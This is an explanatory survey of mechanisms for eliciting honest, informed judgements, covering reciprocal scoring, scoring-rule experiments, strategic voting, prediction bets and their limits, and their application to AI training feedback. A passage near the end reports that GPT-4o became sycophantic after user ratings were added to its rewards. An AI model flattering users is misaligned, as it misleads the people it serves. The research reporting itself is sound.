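In reciprocal scoring, each forecaster gives a single number. The designer divides forecasters into two groups and pays each forecaster for predicting the other group's median forecast. Karger and colleagues developed the method for questions that nobody can settle, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented.

Paying people to predict each other's answers, like other payments for agreement, lets them agree on an answer that took no work. If three forecasters share a prize only when they give the same number, they can all say that pandemics will kill nobody in the next century, or all give the first figure they find online. Karger and colleagues argue that one forecaster whom the others know to be diligent is enough to prevent this, as long as everyone who does the work expects to reach the same answer. They therefore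 recruit people with strong track records.

In the first study, 1,284 people on Prolific forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. In the first, $100 prizes went to the five people whose forecasts came closest to the real outcomes. In the second, the prizes went to those who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 "superforecasters", who had performed exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. In the third, the winners were drawn at random.

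| Group | Median error on the central forecast | Median error on the full range of forecasts | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Paid for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Paid for matching the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Errors are in standard deviations, with the random-prize group's average set to zero, so lower is better. Predicting the panel worked as well as predicting the outcome on the central forecast. It did slightly but significantly worse on the full range, which also included forecasts of how high or low each quantity might go. Both incentives closed only about a third of the gap in central forecasts between the random-prize group and the superforecasters.

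This is good evidence that people will work to predict what experts think. It is weaker evidence for a system with no answer key, because the researchers rewarded the superforecasters for matching the real outcomes. The panel's forecasts were therefore still tied to the truth, much as the layers of students in Gao and colleagues' scheme are tied to trusted graders.

The second study had no such anchor. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters estimated how 13 policies, two of which combined others, would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams didn't communicate, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 correlated at 0.83. They rated a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order most effective, estimating it would prevent more than 40,000 deaths in 2020.

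Agreement between the teams does not show that they were right, since both could read the same news and epidemiological models. The forecasters' median estimate for US deaths in 2021 without new policies was about 110,000, but the country had recorded nearly 317,000 by late September. Some later research supported the policy rankings, including the low rank of bans on gatherings of more than 50 people. But several studies found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy, although the order they considered was stricter than most real ones.

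In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters (37%) said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They put the average difference at 15%. The payment gives them a reason to do this whenever they think the other team is wrong or lacks information they have.

Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the prize depends on the team's median, so whoever finds the fact also has to convince the others. Raters usually work alone. If a tenth of them look up lisinopril and tell nobody, the median doesn't change, and the report that best predicts the uninformed majority's answer still earns the most. The surprisingly popular rule handles this case better because raters give their own answer separately from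 their prediction.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) proposes reciprocal scoring for long-range questions too, including which measures would most reduce the risk of catastrophe.

### How people respond to scoring rules

All these methods rely on people giving their real predictions when a formula pays them most for honesty. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested this with students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each round, a red or blue urn was first chosen at random. Participants knew the chance that it was red, such as 8 in 10, and only had to report that chance as their first guess.

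Participants were paid through a lottery version of the quadratic rule. A participant who reported a probability q of red won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. Honest reporting gives the best overall chance of winning, so it is the best choice even for people who dislike risk. When the chance of red is 80%, the options include the following.

| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
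|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Participants who saw these odds as they moved a slider gave false reports 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who knew only that honest reporting gave them the best chance of winning. The difference came from cases where the true chance was not 50%. In those cases, false reports fell from 52.8% to 20.3% when the researchers withheld the odds. False reports from participants who saw the odds also tended to move towards 50%.

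The table shows why someone whose belief is 80% might report 70%. Doing so lowers their overall chance of winning by one percentage point, but raises it from 36% to 51% if the less likely outcome occurs. Some participants said afterwards that they had kept their reports at 50% to guarantee a 75% chance of winning. A calculator that worked out the overall chance reduced false reports to 32.5%, still well above the rate among people who saw no odds. When Danz and colleagues offered another group the same lotteries without asking for a belief, most did not choose the one with the best chance of winning.

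*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalysed the data and confirmed the pull towards the centre. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) found that false reports also rose when participants saw the incentives of another common method, known as BDM. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), a review of such experiments, concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

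Shifting predictions towards 50% would particularly harm the surprisingly popular rule, because it hides the difference between how raters expected others to answer and how they did answer. A designer could withhold the formula and tell raters, truthfully, that honest predictions pay best. But raters may work out the incentives from their pay. In another of the 2022 treatments, participants saw no odds while guessing but learned after each round what chance of winning they had earned. The share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Paying raters one total for a large batch, instead of showing a score for each item, would give them less information about the incentives.

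## Predicting a vote before casting one

Sometimes a designer needs a decision that applies to everyone. For example, an AI company might have to decide whether its assistant answers questions about drug interactions itself (behaviour A) or sends users to a pharmacist (behaviour B). The company could draw a panel of raters from its users and let them vote. Each rater would prefer A or B if they knew enough, but finding out which one takes time.

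*Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) proposes a two-stage mechanism for such decisions, in which raters predict the result of the vote before casting their own votes. An ordinary majority vote gives raters little reason to inform themselves, and can even give them a reason to vote against their own best guess.

### Three ways a majority vote fails

A single vote changes the result only if the other votes are tied. On a panel of 101, where each of the others independently has a 60% chance of voting for A, this happens about 1% of the time. If a rater values getting the behaviour they prefer at $100, working out which behaviour they prefer is worth at most about $1 to them, so it doesn't justify $3 of effort. On a panel of 1,001, the chance of a tie is about one in 30 billion.

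Even a rater who knows that their vote will decide the outcome may learn too little, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose the same behaviour is better for everyone, and getting it is worth $20 to each of the 101 raters. A rater who starts at 50% gains $10 on average by finding out which behaviour is better, so they won't find out if it costs $15. The panel would gain $1,010 on average, and the company's other users would benefit too.

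A less obvious problem affects half-informed raters. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 holds that a majority is more reliable than any one voter if each is right more than half the time. Most proofs assume that people vote sincerely, meaning for the option they currently think is better. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that sincere voting may not be an equilibrium even when everyone wants the same outcome. A vote matters only when the other votes are tied, so a rational voter considers what a tie would imply about the options.

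*The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the reasoning with a vote on COVID policy, and its numbers also fit three raters choosing between A and B. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be the better behaviour for everyone. A quick look gives a rater a good impression of A 90% of the time if A is better, and 40% of the time if B is better. A rater with a good impression of A should therefore be 69% confident that A is better (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4)).

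Now suppose the other two raters vote according to their impressions. They split with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% if A is better and 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% if B is better, so a split is evidence for B. Combining it with the rater's own good impression, the chance that A is better is

(0.9 × 0.18) / (0.9 × 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.48) ≈ 46%.

The rater should vote for B, despite being 69% confident in A.

| How the three raters vote | Right if A is better | Right if B is better | Average |
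|---|---|---|---|
| All follow their impressions | 97.2% | 64.8% | 81.0% |
| Two follow their impressions, one always votes B | 81.0% | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| All always vote B | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |

When one rater votes this way, the panel does slightly better, because the extra vote for B offsets A's tendency to look good. But if all three do, they all vote for B whatever they saw, and the panel is no more accurate than a coin toss. The votes also make poor preference data, since a vote for B can come from someone who thinks A is better.

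It is unclear how many people reason like this. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) assumes that people who vote always follow their own signal, which it calls the more common assumption. Camara, Immorlica and Lucier cite laboratory evidence from Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey that poorly informed voters may abstain or appear to vote against their own interests.

Strategic voting can also work well in large groups. Han and colleagues prove that as the number of voters grows, plain majority rule almost always reaches the decision that an informed majority would want. This holds in any equilibrium where no group of voters could gain much by changing their votes together. But the proof assumes that voters get their information without effort and know how reliable everyone else's information is, so it does not apply when people have to be persuaded to learn.

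### Majority rule with a bet on the result

The mechanism that Camara and colleagues call majority-rule-with-betting has five steps:

1. The designer announces the rules, and each rater decides how much to learn.
2. Each rater predicts what share of the votes will go to B, leaving out their own. The prediction can be a full set of probabilities for the possible shares.
3. Each rater votes for A or B.
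4. The designer adopts the majority's choice with probability 1 − δ. With a small probability δ, the designer instead draws one rater at random and adopts that rater's choice.
5. The designer pays each rater for the accuracy of their prediction, using a proper scoring rule multiplied by a stake, λ.

Predictions affect only what raters earn, whereas under the surprisingly popular rule they help determine which option wins. Every vote counts equally. The designer funds all the payments. Having raters bet against each other would cost less, but Camara and colleagues expect that raters would then decline to bet. Someone who shares your starting beliefs and sees you eager to bet has reason to suspect that you know something that they don't.

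The bet rewards learning because a rater's own value helps to predict how others will vote. It also deals with the half-informed rater's problem. Let v be the rater's value for B compared with A, so that a positive v means they would prefer B. A sincere rater votes for B when

E[v | what the rater knows] ≥ 0,

where E stands for the average expected value. A strategic rater instead votes for B when

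E[v | what the rater knows, and the others are tied] ≥ 0.

The two rules can differ only if a tie would give the rater information about v. If the vote is related to v, learning v would help the rater predict the vote. With a large enough bet, the rater does better to learn v, and a tie then gives no further information about it. If the vote is unrelated to v, a tie gives no information about v at all. In both cases the rater votes sincerely, because the two rules recommend the same vote.

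In the three-rater example, a modest stake is enough to make checking worthwhile. Suppose the designer pays each rater $100 × (1 − (p − s)²), where p is the share of the other two votes that the rater predicts for A and s is the actual share. If the others follow their impressions, A gets 90% of their votes on average when it is better and 40% when it is not. A rater with a good impression of A predicts about 75%. Finding out which behaviour is better would raise that rater's average pay by $5.33, and would raise the average pay of a rater with a bad impression of A by $3.06. Both gains exceed the $3 cost of checking, and they are four times as large if the other two raters have also checked.

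So all three raters can check, vote for the better behaviour and predict a unanimous result. If they do, the panel is always right, up from 81% when everyone followed their impressions. But each rater collects the full $100 for $3 of work.

### What the random voter is for

Suppose each of the three raters expects the other two to vote for A regardless of what those two see. Without the random draw, no single vote could change the result, so even a rater with a bad impression of A would have no reason to vote for B. Always voting for A would therefore be an equilibrium, and everyone could predict the result perfectly without learning anything.

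The random draw rules it out by giving each of the n raters on a panel a chance of at least δ/n of deciding alone. If that happens, the other votes don't matter, so the rater does best to choose the behaviour they think is better. A rater with a bad impression of A is 86% confident that B is better, so they vote for B. Without the draw, raters might also have to work out what they would believe after an event that cannot happen.

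But a small chance of deciding calls for a large bet. The theory has to rule out that a decisive vote would tell a rater something new about their value, and a rare event has little effect on the score for a prediction. In the proof, keeping even one rater close to sincere requires a stake that grows faster than

(n/δ)².

For a panel of 100 with a 1% chance of a random draw, this expression equals 100 million. It comes from a general bound that has to cover very unfavourable cases, so it does not estimate what a real panel would need. In the three-rater example, $100 was enough, but the proof does not guarantee that a stake the company can afford will work.

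### What Theorem 3 guarantees

Camara and colleagues' Theorem 3 concerns a series of mechanisms, one for each panel size. As the panel grows, the theorem makes two promises about the average benefit to the population:

- In every equilibrium, the result is at least as good as choosing the option that looks best before anyone learns anything.
- In at least one equilibrium, the result is as good as if the designer knew the circumstances and chose the better option.

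The mechanisms are detail-free, but raters must share the same starting beliefs, and each must be able to learn their own value at some finite cost. The theorem sets no limit on the designer's budget or the number of raters. It excludes the panel's learning costs from the benefit because the panel is small compared with the population.

Camara and colleagues prove the theorem for majority-rule-with-betting only under the simplifying assumptions that everyone's preference is equally strong, with a value of either 1 or −1, and that a rater can learn either their exact value or nothing.

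Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, 70% of users would prefer B if they were informed, and in the other, 40% would. An uninformed rater thinks there is a 55% chance that they would prefer B if informed, so they vote for it. Counting the benefit of A as zero, the average benefit per user is as follows.

| Decision | If 70% prefer B | If 40% prefer B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
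| B in the first situation, A in the second | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |

With a large enough stake, it is an equilibrium for all raters to learn their values. Someone who finds that they prefer B expects about 59% of the others to vote for it, while someone who finds that they prefer A expects 50%. Because this difference is small, the stake would have to be about $1,470 under the quadratic payment used above to make $3 of effort worthwhile. Roughly 70% of a large informed panel then votes for B in one situation and 40% in the other, and the majority is right in both.

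In another equilibrium, nobody learns. All the raters vote for B and correctly predict that everyone else will, so learning would not improve their predictions. B always wins, and the average benefit is 0.1, which the company could have had without a panel. This is the worst outcome the theorem allows. Ordinary majority voting can do even worse when voters are not sincere, as in an example by Ali, Mihm and Siga that Camara and colleagues cite.

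The simplifying assumptions matter because a majority vote ignores how strongly people feel and how much they know. If 60 people would each gain $1 from B and 40 would each lose $5, B wins the vote and the group loses $140. A similar problem arises when preferences are equally strong but some people are unsure which option they prefer. Suppose 40 raters are sure that they prefer A, and 60 think there is a 55% chance that they prefer B. B wins by 20 votes, although its expected total value is 60 × (0.55 − 0.45) − 40 = −34.

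To cover these cases, Camara and colleagues use a different second stage, based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. Raters state in dollars how much more B is worth to them than A, and the option with the higher total wins. A rater whose report changes the result pays the others' net loss. If the other reports favour A by $30 and one rater reports valuing B $50 more than A, B wins and that rater pays $30. Overstating or understating the $50 cannot help the rater, since the price depends only on the other reports.

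This general version also adds a random amount to the total, so that no rater can tell exactly when their report will matter. If the designer draws a single rater to decide, that rater gets B only if the value they report is at least as high as a randomly chosen price, which they then pay. The stakes in the proof grow with the seventh power of the panel size, so doubling the panel multiplies them by 128.

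Paying to change the result amounts to buying votes, which Camara and colleagues call a "nonstarter" in many applications. Theorem 3 therefore applies in full only to a mechanism that few organisations would adopt. The version without vote buying has been proved only for people who care equally and know either everything or nothing about their own value. No experiment has yet tested either version.

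### Combining what voters already know

In *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, Schoenebeck and Tao (2021) consider voters who already hold some information and will not get more. Their mechanism relies on voters caring about the result rather than on payments, and uses the voters' predictions to choose the winner.

Their example is a university department deciding whether to hire someone. Everyone has read the candidate's CV and then held an individual interview. A short questionnaire asks each member to choose one of four answers:

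- (a) I want to accept the candidate whatever my colleagues think.
- (b) I want to reject the candidate whatever my colleagues think.
- (c) The interview made me more inclined to accept.
- (d) The interview made me more inclined to reject.

Those who choose (c) or (d) also predict what percentage of the department will choose (a) or (c). The question is about how the interview changed their mind, so someone who raised their estimated chance that the candidate is good from 10% to 30% should choose (c), even if they would still vote to reject.

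If more than half the department chooses (a), or more than half chooses (b), that side wins. Otherwise, the mechanism compares the share choosing (a) or (c) with the median prediction and accepts the candidate if the share is higher. To calculate the median, it counts everyone who chose (a) as predicting 0% and everyone who chose (b) as predicting 100%.

Suppose that 25 of a department's 101 members are firmly in favour of hiring a candidate, 25 are firmly against, and 51 want to hire the candidate only if the candidate is good. Good and weak candidates are equally common. Good candidates make a favourable impression in 80% of interviews and weak ones in 60%. About 65% of the department will choose (a) or (c) for a good candidate and 55% for a weak one, so a majority leans towards accepting whether the candidate is good or weak.

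Members who had a good interview predict about 61%, and those who had a bad one predict about 58%. The median prediction is normally 61%, which is below a good candidate's 65% and above a weak candidate's 55%, so the mechanism usually makes the right choice in both cases. With 101 members, it would be right roughly 94% of the time.

Schoenebeck and Tao prove that if everyone answers truthfully, the chance of choosing what an informed majority would want is at least

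1 − 2 exp(−2c²αT),

where T is the number of voters and α is the share whose preference depends on the facts. The number c is a third of the smallest gap among the predictions and the shares that voters would expect if they knew the truth. The error therefore falls exponentially as the group grows, but the bound is cautious. In the hiring example, it guarantees 95% accuracy only with nearly 15,000 voters.

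Truthful answers are also close to an equilibrium in which no group can gain by deviating. Voters whose preference depends on the facts already get what they want almost every time. Those who firmly favour the candidate cannot help their side by lying, because the mechanism already counts them as yes votes and gives them the lowest possible prediction. The same holds in reverse for firm opponents. The two camps also cannot both gain from the same change.

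The proof assumes that everyone knows how many colleagues are in each camp, starts from the same beliefs and knows how often interviews mislead. The main version also allows only two states of the world and two impressions, though extensions relax this. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that without knowledge of the camps' sizes, no mechanism can combine this resistance to group manipulation with a high chance of the right result. Colleagues in one department may know each other well enough to judge those sizes, but raters recruited online probably don't.

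The mechanism does not reward voters for preparing. A department member who skims the CV and barely listens in the interview saves time, and their answer will rarely change the result. The mechanism can correct for a bias that voters share, but only if their impressions still differ between good and weak candidates. Majority-rule-with-betting can pay people to find out more, but only if each of them could learn their own value. Schoenebeck and Tao's mechanism does not require this, so it can still work when the facts will not be known for years.

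## What these mechanisms cannot find out

A panel's vote can decide which behaviour a company adopts, but the company may also want to know how many people would be unhappy with it. For example, it might ask what share of its users would object, once informed, to an assistant that answers questions about drug interactions itself. It could have a panel score the behaviour from 0 to 10 and count the scores below 3. Camara and colleagues prove that when learning takes effort, no payment scheme can be relied on to reveal this share, however much the company spends.

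### The average and nothing else

The result covers any statistic calculated by applying a formula σ to each person's informed score v and averaging over the population. If σ(v) is v, the statistic is the average score. If σ(v) is 1 for scores below 3 and 0 for the rest, it is the share of people who would object. If σ(v) is v², it is the average squared score, which the designer needs to calculate how widely opinions vary.

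The first version of Camara and colleagues' paper, from May 2025, sets two standards for a mechanism that estimates such a statistic. The stronger standard requires the designer's estimate to approach the true statistic in every equilibrium as the panel grows. By Theorem 1, only a statistic that is the same in every population meets this standard, and a designer doesn't need a panel to find its value.

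The weaker standard requires the right answer in at least one equilibrium and limits the damage in the others. In no equilibrium may the average squared error exceed that of someone who knows only what the raters knew before learning anything. By Theorem 2, a statistic meets this standard exactly when

σ(v) = a + bv

for some fixed numbers a and b. This is the average, up to rescaling, and the designer can estimate it by having raters predict the average reported score before they give their own. The share who would object does not have this form.

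The July 2025 version also states the limit as Theorem 2, using the designer's loss, which is the penalty for a wrong estimate. The theorem rules out the guarantee for losses that are not "square-like". The best single guess is the average when the penalty is the square of the error, but it is the median when, for example, the penalty is the size of the error.

Even the average fails the stronger standard. Suppose the behaviour is equally likely to be worth 10 to everyone or 0 to everyone, and finding out which takes more effort than it is worth to a rater personally. If no rater finds out, they all report 5, and betting gives none of them a reason to find out, as with votes. The estimate is then off by 5, a squared error of 25. An uninformed guess has the same error, so this equilibrium meets the weaker standard.

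### Two populations with the same reports

The proof for other statistics compares two populations that produce identical reports. In the divided population, half of the users would score the behaviour 0 once informed, and half would score it 10. In the uniform population, everyone would score it 5 once informed. Raters know which population they belong to, but the company doesn't. Raters in the divided population don't know which half they are in until they make the effort to become informed.

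| | Divided population | Uniform population |
|---|---|---|
| Informed scores | Half 0, half 10 | All 5 |
| Average score | 5 | 5 |
| Share who would object | 50% | 0% |
| Reports if nobody in the divided population learns | All 5 | All 5 |

The average is right in both cases, because half of the uninformed raters in the divided population report scores 5 points too high and half report scores 5 points too low. The share of scores below 3 comes out as 0% in both cases, which is badly wrong for the divided population.

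Asking cleverer questions does not solve the problem. Suppose each point is worth $1 to the rater, and the company can give a rater the behaviour in their own assistant, depending on the reports. A rater's average gain from a report is then the chance of getting the behaviour times its expected value to them, plus the average payment. An uninformed rater in the divided population expects the behaviour to be worth $5, so they rank every possible report exactly as someone in the uniform population does. So for any equilibrium in which everyone in the divided population stays uninformed, the uniform population has an equilibrium with the same reports. The company would calculate the same figure from those reports for both populations, so it cannot get both 50% and 0%.

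All of this holds only if learning costs too much. Camara and colleagues show that a rater who skips learning and always sends the report that suits a value of $10 gives up at most $20. So if learning costs more than $20, no payment scheme can get the rater to learn.

That bound is loose. In this example, the company can do no better than offer the behaviour for $5. An informed rater buys it if it is worth $10 to them, which yields a $5 profit half the time, or $2.50 on average. An uninformed rater makes no profit on average, so becoming informed is not worth even $3 of effort.

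### Why larger bets do not help

With majority-rule-with-betting, a rater's own value could help them predict the vote, so a large enough stake made learning that value worthwhile. In the divided population, each rater's value is like a separate coin toss. A rater who learns that they would score the behaviour 0 still expects half of the others to score it 0. Learning their own value doesn't improve their prediction, so no stake is large enough to make it worthwhile.

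The values are independent here because the raters already know how opinion is divided. If they thought the two populations equally likely, they could tell which one they were in by learning their own score. Suppose everyone else learns their score, and the company pays for predictions of the share who would object, using the quadratic rule with a $100 stake. An uninformed rater's best prediction is 25%, which is off by 25 percentage points in either population. Learning their score would be worth $6.25 to them, more than the $3 of effort. The problem is therefore most serious when raters know something about the population that the company doesn't.

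The company could ask every rater how opinion is divided, and fine them all if their answers differ. Honesty would be an equilibrium, but so would giving a false answer that everyone expected everyone else to give. Camara and colleagues discuss this kind of scheme and reject it because most of its equilibria are untruthful.

Their weaker standard also excludes it. Raters in both populations know the share for certain, so the error without further learning is zero, and every equilibrium must give the exact share. This is demanding for a company that starts with no idea of the share. Camara and colleagues accept that a designer who ignored bad equilibria altogether might learn more, but expect that this would take particularly unrealistic mechanisms.

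### Which assumptions matter

A few well-informed raters would not solve the problem. Suppose a fifth of raters in the divided population learn their values without effort. Then 10% of the panel reports 0, 10% reports 10 and the other 80% reports 5. The company could discard the 5s as uninformed and conclude, correctly, that half of the population would object. But it would receive the same reports from a population in which 80% really would score the behaviour 5 and only 10% would object. Discarding the 5s would then give an estimate of 50%, which is five times too high.

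Making learning cheaper does not remove the limit either, because the scores in the example can be closer together. If half of the population has an informed score of 2.95 and the other half has 3.05, the share below 3 is again 50%, compared with 0% in a population where everyone's score is exactly 3. Learning is now worth at most 2.5 cents to a rater, so a cost of 3 cents is enough to prevent it.

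The limit also holds when raters' values are slightly correlated, according to Camara and colleagues. Small correlations make bets very expensive. If the share of users who would object is equally likely to be 40% or 60%, a quadratic bet on that share needs a stake of $7,500 per rater to cover $3 of effort. If the possible shares are 49% and 51%, the stake must be $75 million. A designer who doesn't know the correlation can't tell whether a given stake is large enough.

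Seeking an approximate answer is more promising. The theorems require the exact statistic in the limit, and Camara and colleagues point out that a designer might still obtain useful bounds. For example, if the average score is 9 out of 10, fewer than one user in seven can have a score below 3, because the rest cannot score above 10. The bound is much less useful when the average is 5, since up to about 71% of users could then score below 3.

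Approximation works better for some statistics than for others. If half of the scores are 4.95 and half are 5.05, the average squared score is 25.0025, compared with 25 if every score is 5, and a designer could accept that error. But the share of scores above a sharp cut-off can jump from 0% to 50% when scores barely move, although the people near the cut-off would be almost indifferent about which side they were on.

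### When payments are the only tool

Zhang and Chen (2014) found a related limit on getting honest reports from raters who have already learned everything they need, in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*. They assume that raters care only about money, share the same starting beliefs and put in no effort. The designer can pay raters based on everyone's reports but cannot check the reports against the truth.

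Two informed raters from the divided population, one with a score of 0 and one with a score of 10, both expect half of the others to report 0 and half to report 10. The same report would therefore earn either of them the same amount on average, so if reporting 10 pays best for one, it also pays best for the other. Under a flat fee, both may be honest, but lying would pay them just as well.

Zhang and Chen prove that a scheme based on payments alone can make honesty strictly better than lying only if what a rater has seen changes their beliefs about what others have seen, a condition called stochastic relevance. This holds even if the designer knows exactly how raters' information is related.

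They consider this condition weak and think most real situations probably meet it. Their other results are positive. When the condition holds and the designer knows how the signals are related, a generalisation of Miller and colleagues' method makes honesty strictly best.

Another of their mechanisms does not need that knowledge. With three raters, the first reports a signal, the second sees that report and predicts the third's, and the mechanism pays the first partly for the accuracy of the prediction. A false report would mislead the second rater and so reduce the first rater's pay. This mechanism requires a slightly stronger condition on the signals. Neither mechanism is designed to pay for effort.

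The company in the 0-and-10 example can also let a rater's report decide whether they get the behaviour. If it draws a price at random and sells the rater the behaviour whenever their reported value is at least that price, each rater does best by reporting honestly, even when raters' values are independent. The company still cannot make learning worth more than $2.50.

### When efficiency is the goal

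According to Camara and colleagues, a 2002 paper by Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki found that efficient mechanisms, meaning those that produce the greatest total benefit, may not exist when information is costly and people's preferences are correlated.

The difficulty resembles that of the voter whose research would mostly benefit the rest of the panel.

Camara and colleagues' guarantee for votes is weaker than full efficiency. It leaves out the panel's learning costs, and it covers nearly optimal decisions only for large panels in favourable equilibria.

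### A designer who misjudges the raters

*Robust Implementation with Costly Information* (Pei and Strulovici, 2024) describes a limit on a designer who may be wrong about raters' preferences and costs. The designer wants a decision to follow the facts, even if the raters dislike the result, but can never check those facts. The paper's main result is positive, though Camara and colleagues cite it for its negative findings.

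In the paper's example, two investigators can each find out, at a cost, whether a defendant is guilty, and they earn a reward if their reports match. There is a tiny chance that investigator 1 is the defendant's friend and will say "innocent" regardless. Investigator 2 may know just enough to think the friendship more likely than not, and so also say "innocent" to match. An unbiased investigator 1 who suspects that investigator 2 believes this has the same reason to say "innocent", and so on. In the case Pei and Strulovici construct, this reasoning continues until both investigators always say "innocent", however small the original chance of friendship.

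Their remedy is to acquit unless both investigators say "guilty", and to pay more for agreeing on guilt. If agreement pays $10 on "innocent" and $30 on "guilty", then, ignoring the cost of investigating, an investigator who knows the defendant is guilty does better to say so unless they are more than 75% sure the other will say "innocent". The suspicion can therefore spread only if each further step in the chain is at most a third as likely as the one before, which limits the total chance of false reports to 1.5 times the chance of friendship. An investigator biased towards conviction cannot convict the defendant alone, and an extra reporting option deals with biased investigators for whom learning is very expensive.

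Mechanisms of this kind let a designer approximate any desired decision rule in at least one equilibrium, as long as surprises about preferences and costs are rare. If costs can be arbitrarily high, one possible state of the facts must also be more likely than any other at the start.

The error grows with the chance that the designer is wrong about the investigators. If that chance is 10%, then for any mechanism there is a case in which every equilibrium gives the wrong verdict at least 10% of the time, either for guilty defendants or for innocent ones. If the designer knows nothing about the investigators' preferences, no mechanism with a finite set of possible reports can guarantee decisions that depend on the facts.

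Suppose investigator 1 wants a conviction so badly that no payment in the mechanism could stop them from pursuing one. An innocent defendant can then be acquitted only if investigator 2 can send a report that guarantees acquittal whatever investigator 1 says. But if investigator 2 is instead the extremely biased one, and wants an acquittal, they will send that report even when the defendant is guilty. This argument changes only the investigators' preferences, so the limit remains even if the designer knows the exact cost of learning.

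Pei and Strulovici also prove that when learning the facts is burdensome enough, or the investigators don't care whether the decision fits them, no mechanism can rule out an equilibrium in which neither investigates. This holds even if the designer knows the investigators' preferences exactly.

A company avoids part of this problem when it wants to know which behaviour its users would prefer, because informed users have no reason to want a different answer from the one it is looking for. That part of the problem remains when the company wants to know whether an answer is factually correct and its raters would rather see a particular answer win.

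## Applying two-stage mechanisms to feedback that trains AI

Camara and colleagues study market research and voting, not the training of AI. In their running example, OpenAI is about to launch a hypothetical GPT-5 and wants to know how much consumers would gain by upgrading from GPT-4 once they were familiar with the new version. OpenAI does not train the product on their answers. Applying the same mechanisms to training feedback is therefore an extrapolation, and how well it works depends on how closely raters resemble those consumers.

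### A stake in the result

The paper's market-research mechanism, BDM-with-betting, combines a bet on the average reported value with a sale at a randomly drawn price. Anyone who states a value at or above that price has to buy.

The purchase makes exaggeration costly. Suppose the price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10, and someone who values the product at $5 says it is worth $7. A fifth of the time, the price falls between $5 and $7 and they overpay by an average of $1, so exaggerating has an expected cost of 20 cents. A labeller who compares outputs from a model they will never use loses nothing by saying $7.

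The stake is smaller in a vote. On a panel of 100 with a 1% chance that one randomly drawn rater decides the outcome, each rater is the one drawn in one of every 10,000 votes. If the better behaviour is worth $20 to a rater, a dishonest vote costs them a fifth of a cent on average, plus whatever they risk in a near tie. For raters with no stake at all, one equilibrium is for everyone to vote for the first option listed, predict a unanimous result and collect the full prediction bonus without doing any work. The random draw doesn't remove this equilibrium, because these raters don't care which behaviour wins.

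A company can create a stake by recruiting raters from its own users and switching on the winning behaviour in their accounts. Some companies already collect judgements from users. ChatGPT occasionally shows two answers and asks which is better, and Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own prompts. But nobody pays them to look closely. Cai and Li propose drawing the two answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and assume that

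P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2),

where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, and μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model. A user who picks it 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 60%, or mostly clicking at random with μ at 100% and η at 0.2. The clicks alone can't separate these cases, so Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few tens of comparisons by engineers or language experts. Fifty comparisons would leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The formula also treats all carelessness as coin-tossing. If the stronger model writes longer answers, a user who always picks the longer one will look very attentive.

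Using the product doesn't make people study it either. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to the rewards for its GPT-4o model, which became notably sycophantic. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company later said that adding the ratings, along with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had found the model slightly "off", but the company launched it because tests with users had gone well. Those users had every reason to report honestly what they liked, but little reason to consider how months of flattery would affect them.

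### Raters who try to steer the model

Giving raters a stake also gives them a motive to manipulate the training. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study labellers who know exactly what they want and misreport it to steer the final system towards their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes how ordinary RLHF is vulnerable to this because its reward models in effect use a Borda count, which scores an answer by how often it beats each of the others. A labeller who wants answer A to finish ahead of its close rival B can therefore gain by claiming that B is worse than even a bad answer.

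Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under one existing method, a single strategic labeller among k can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, the labeller overstates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. They also prove that any method under which no labeller can ever gain by lying may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average benefit. The second proof uses Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem that, with three or more options, a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between one fixed pair of options.

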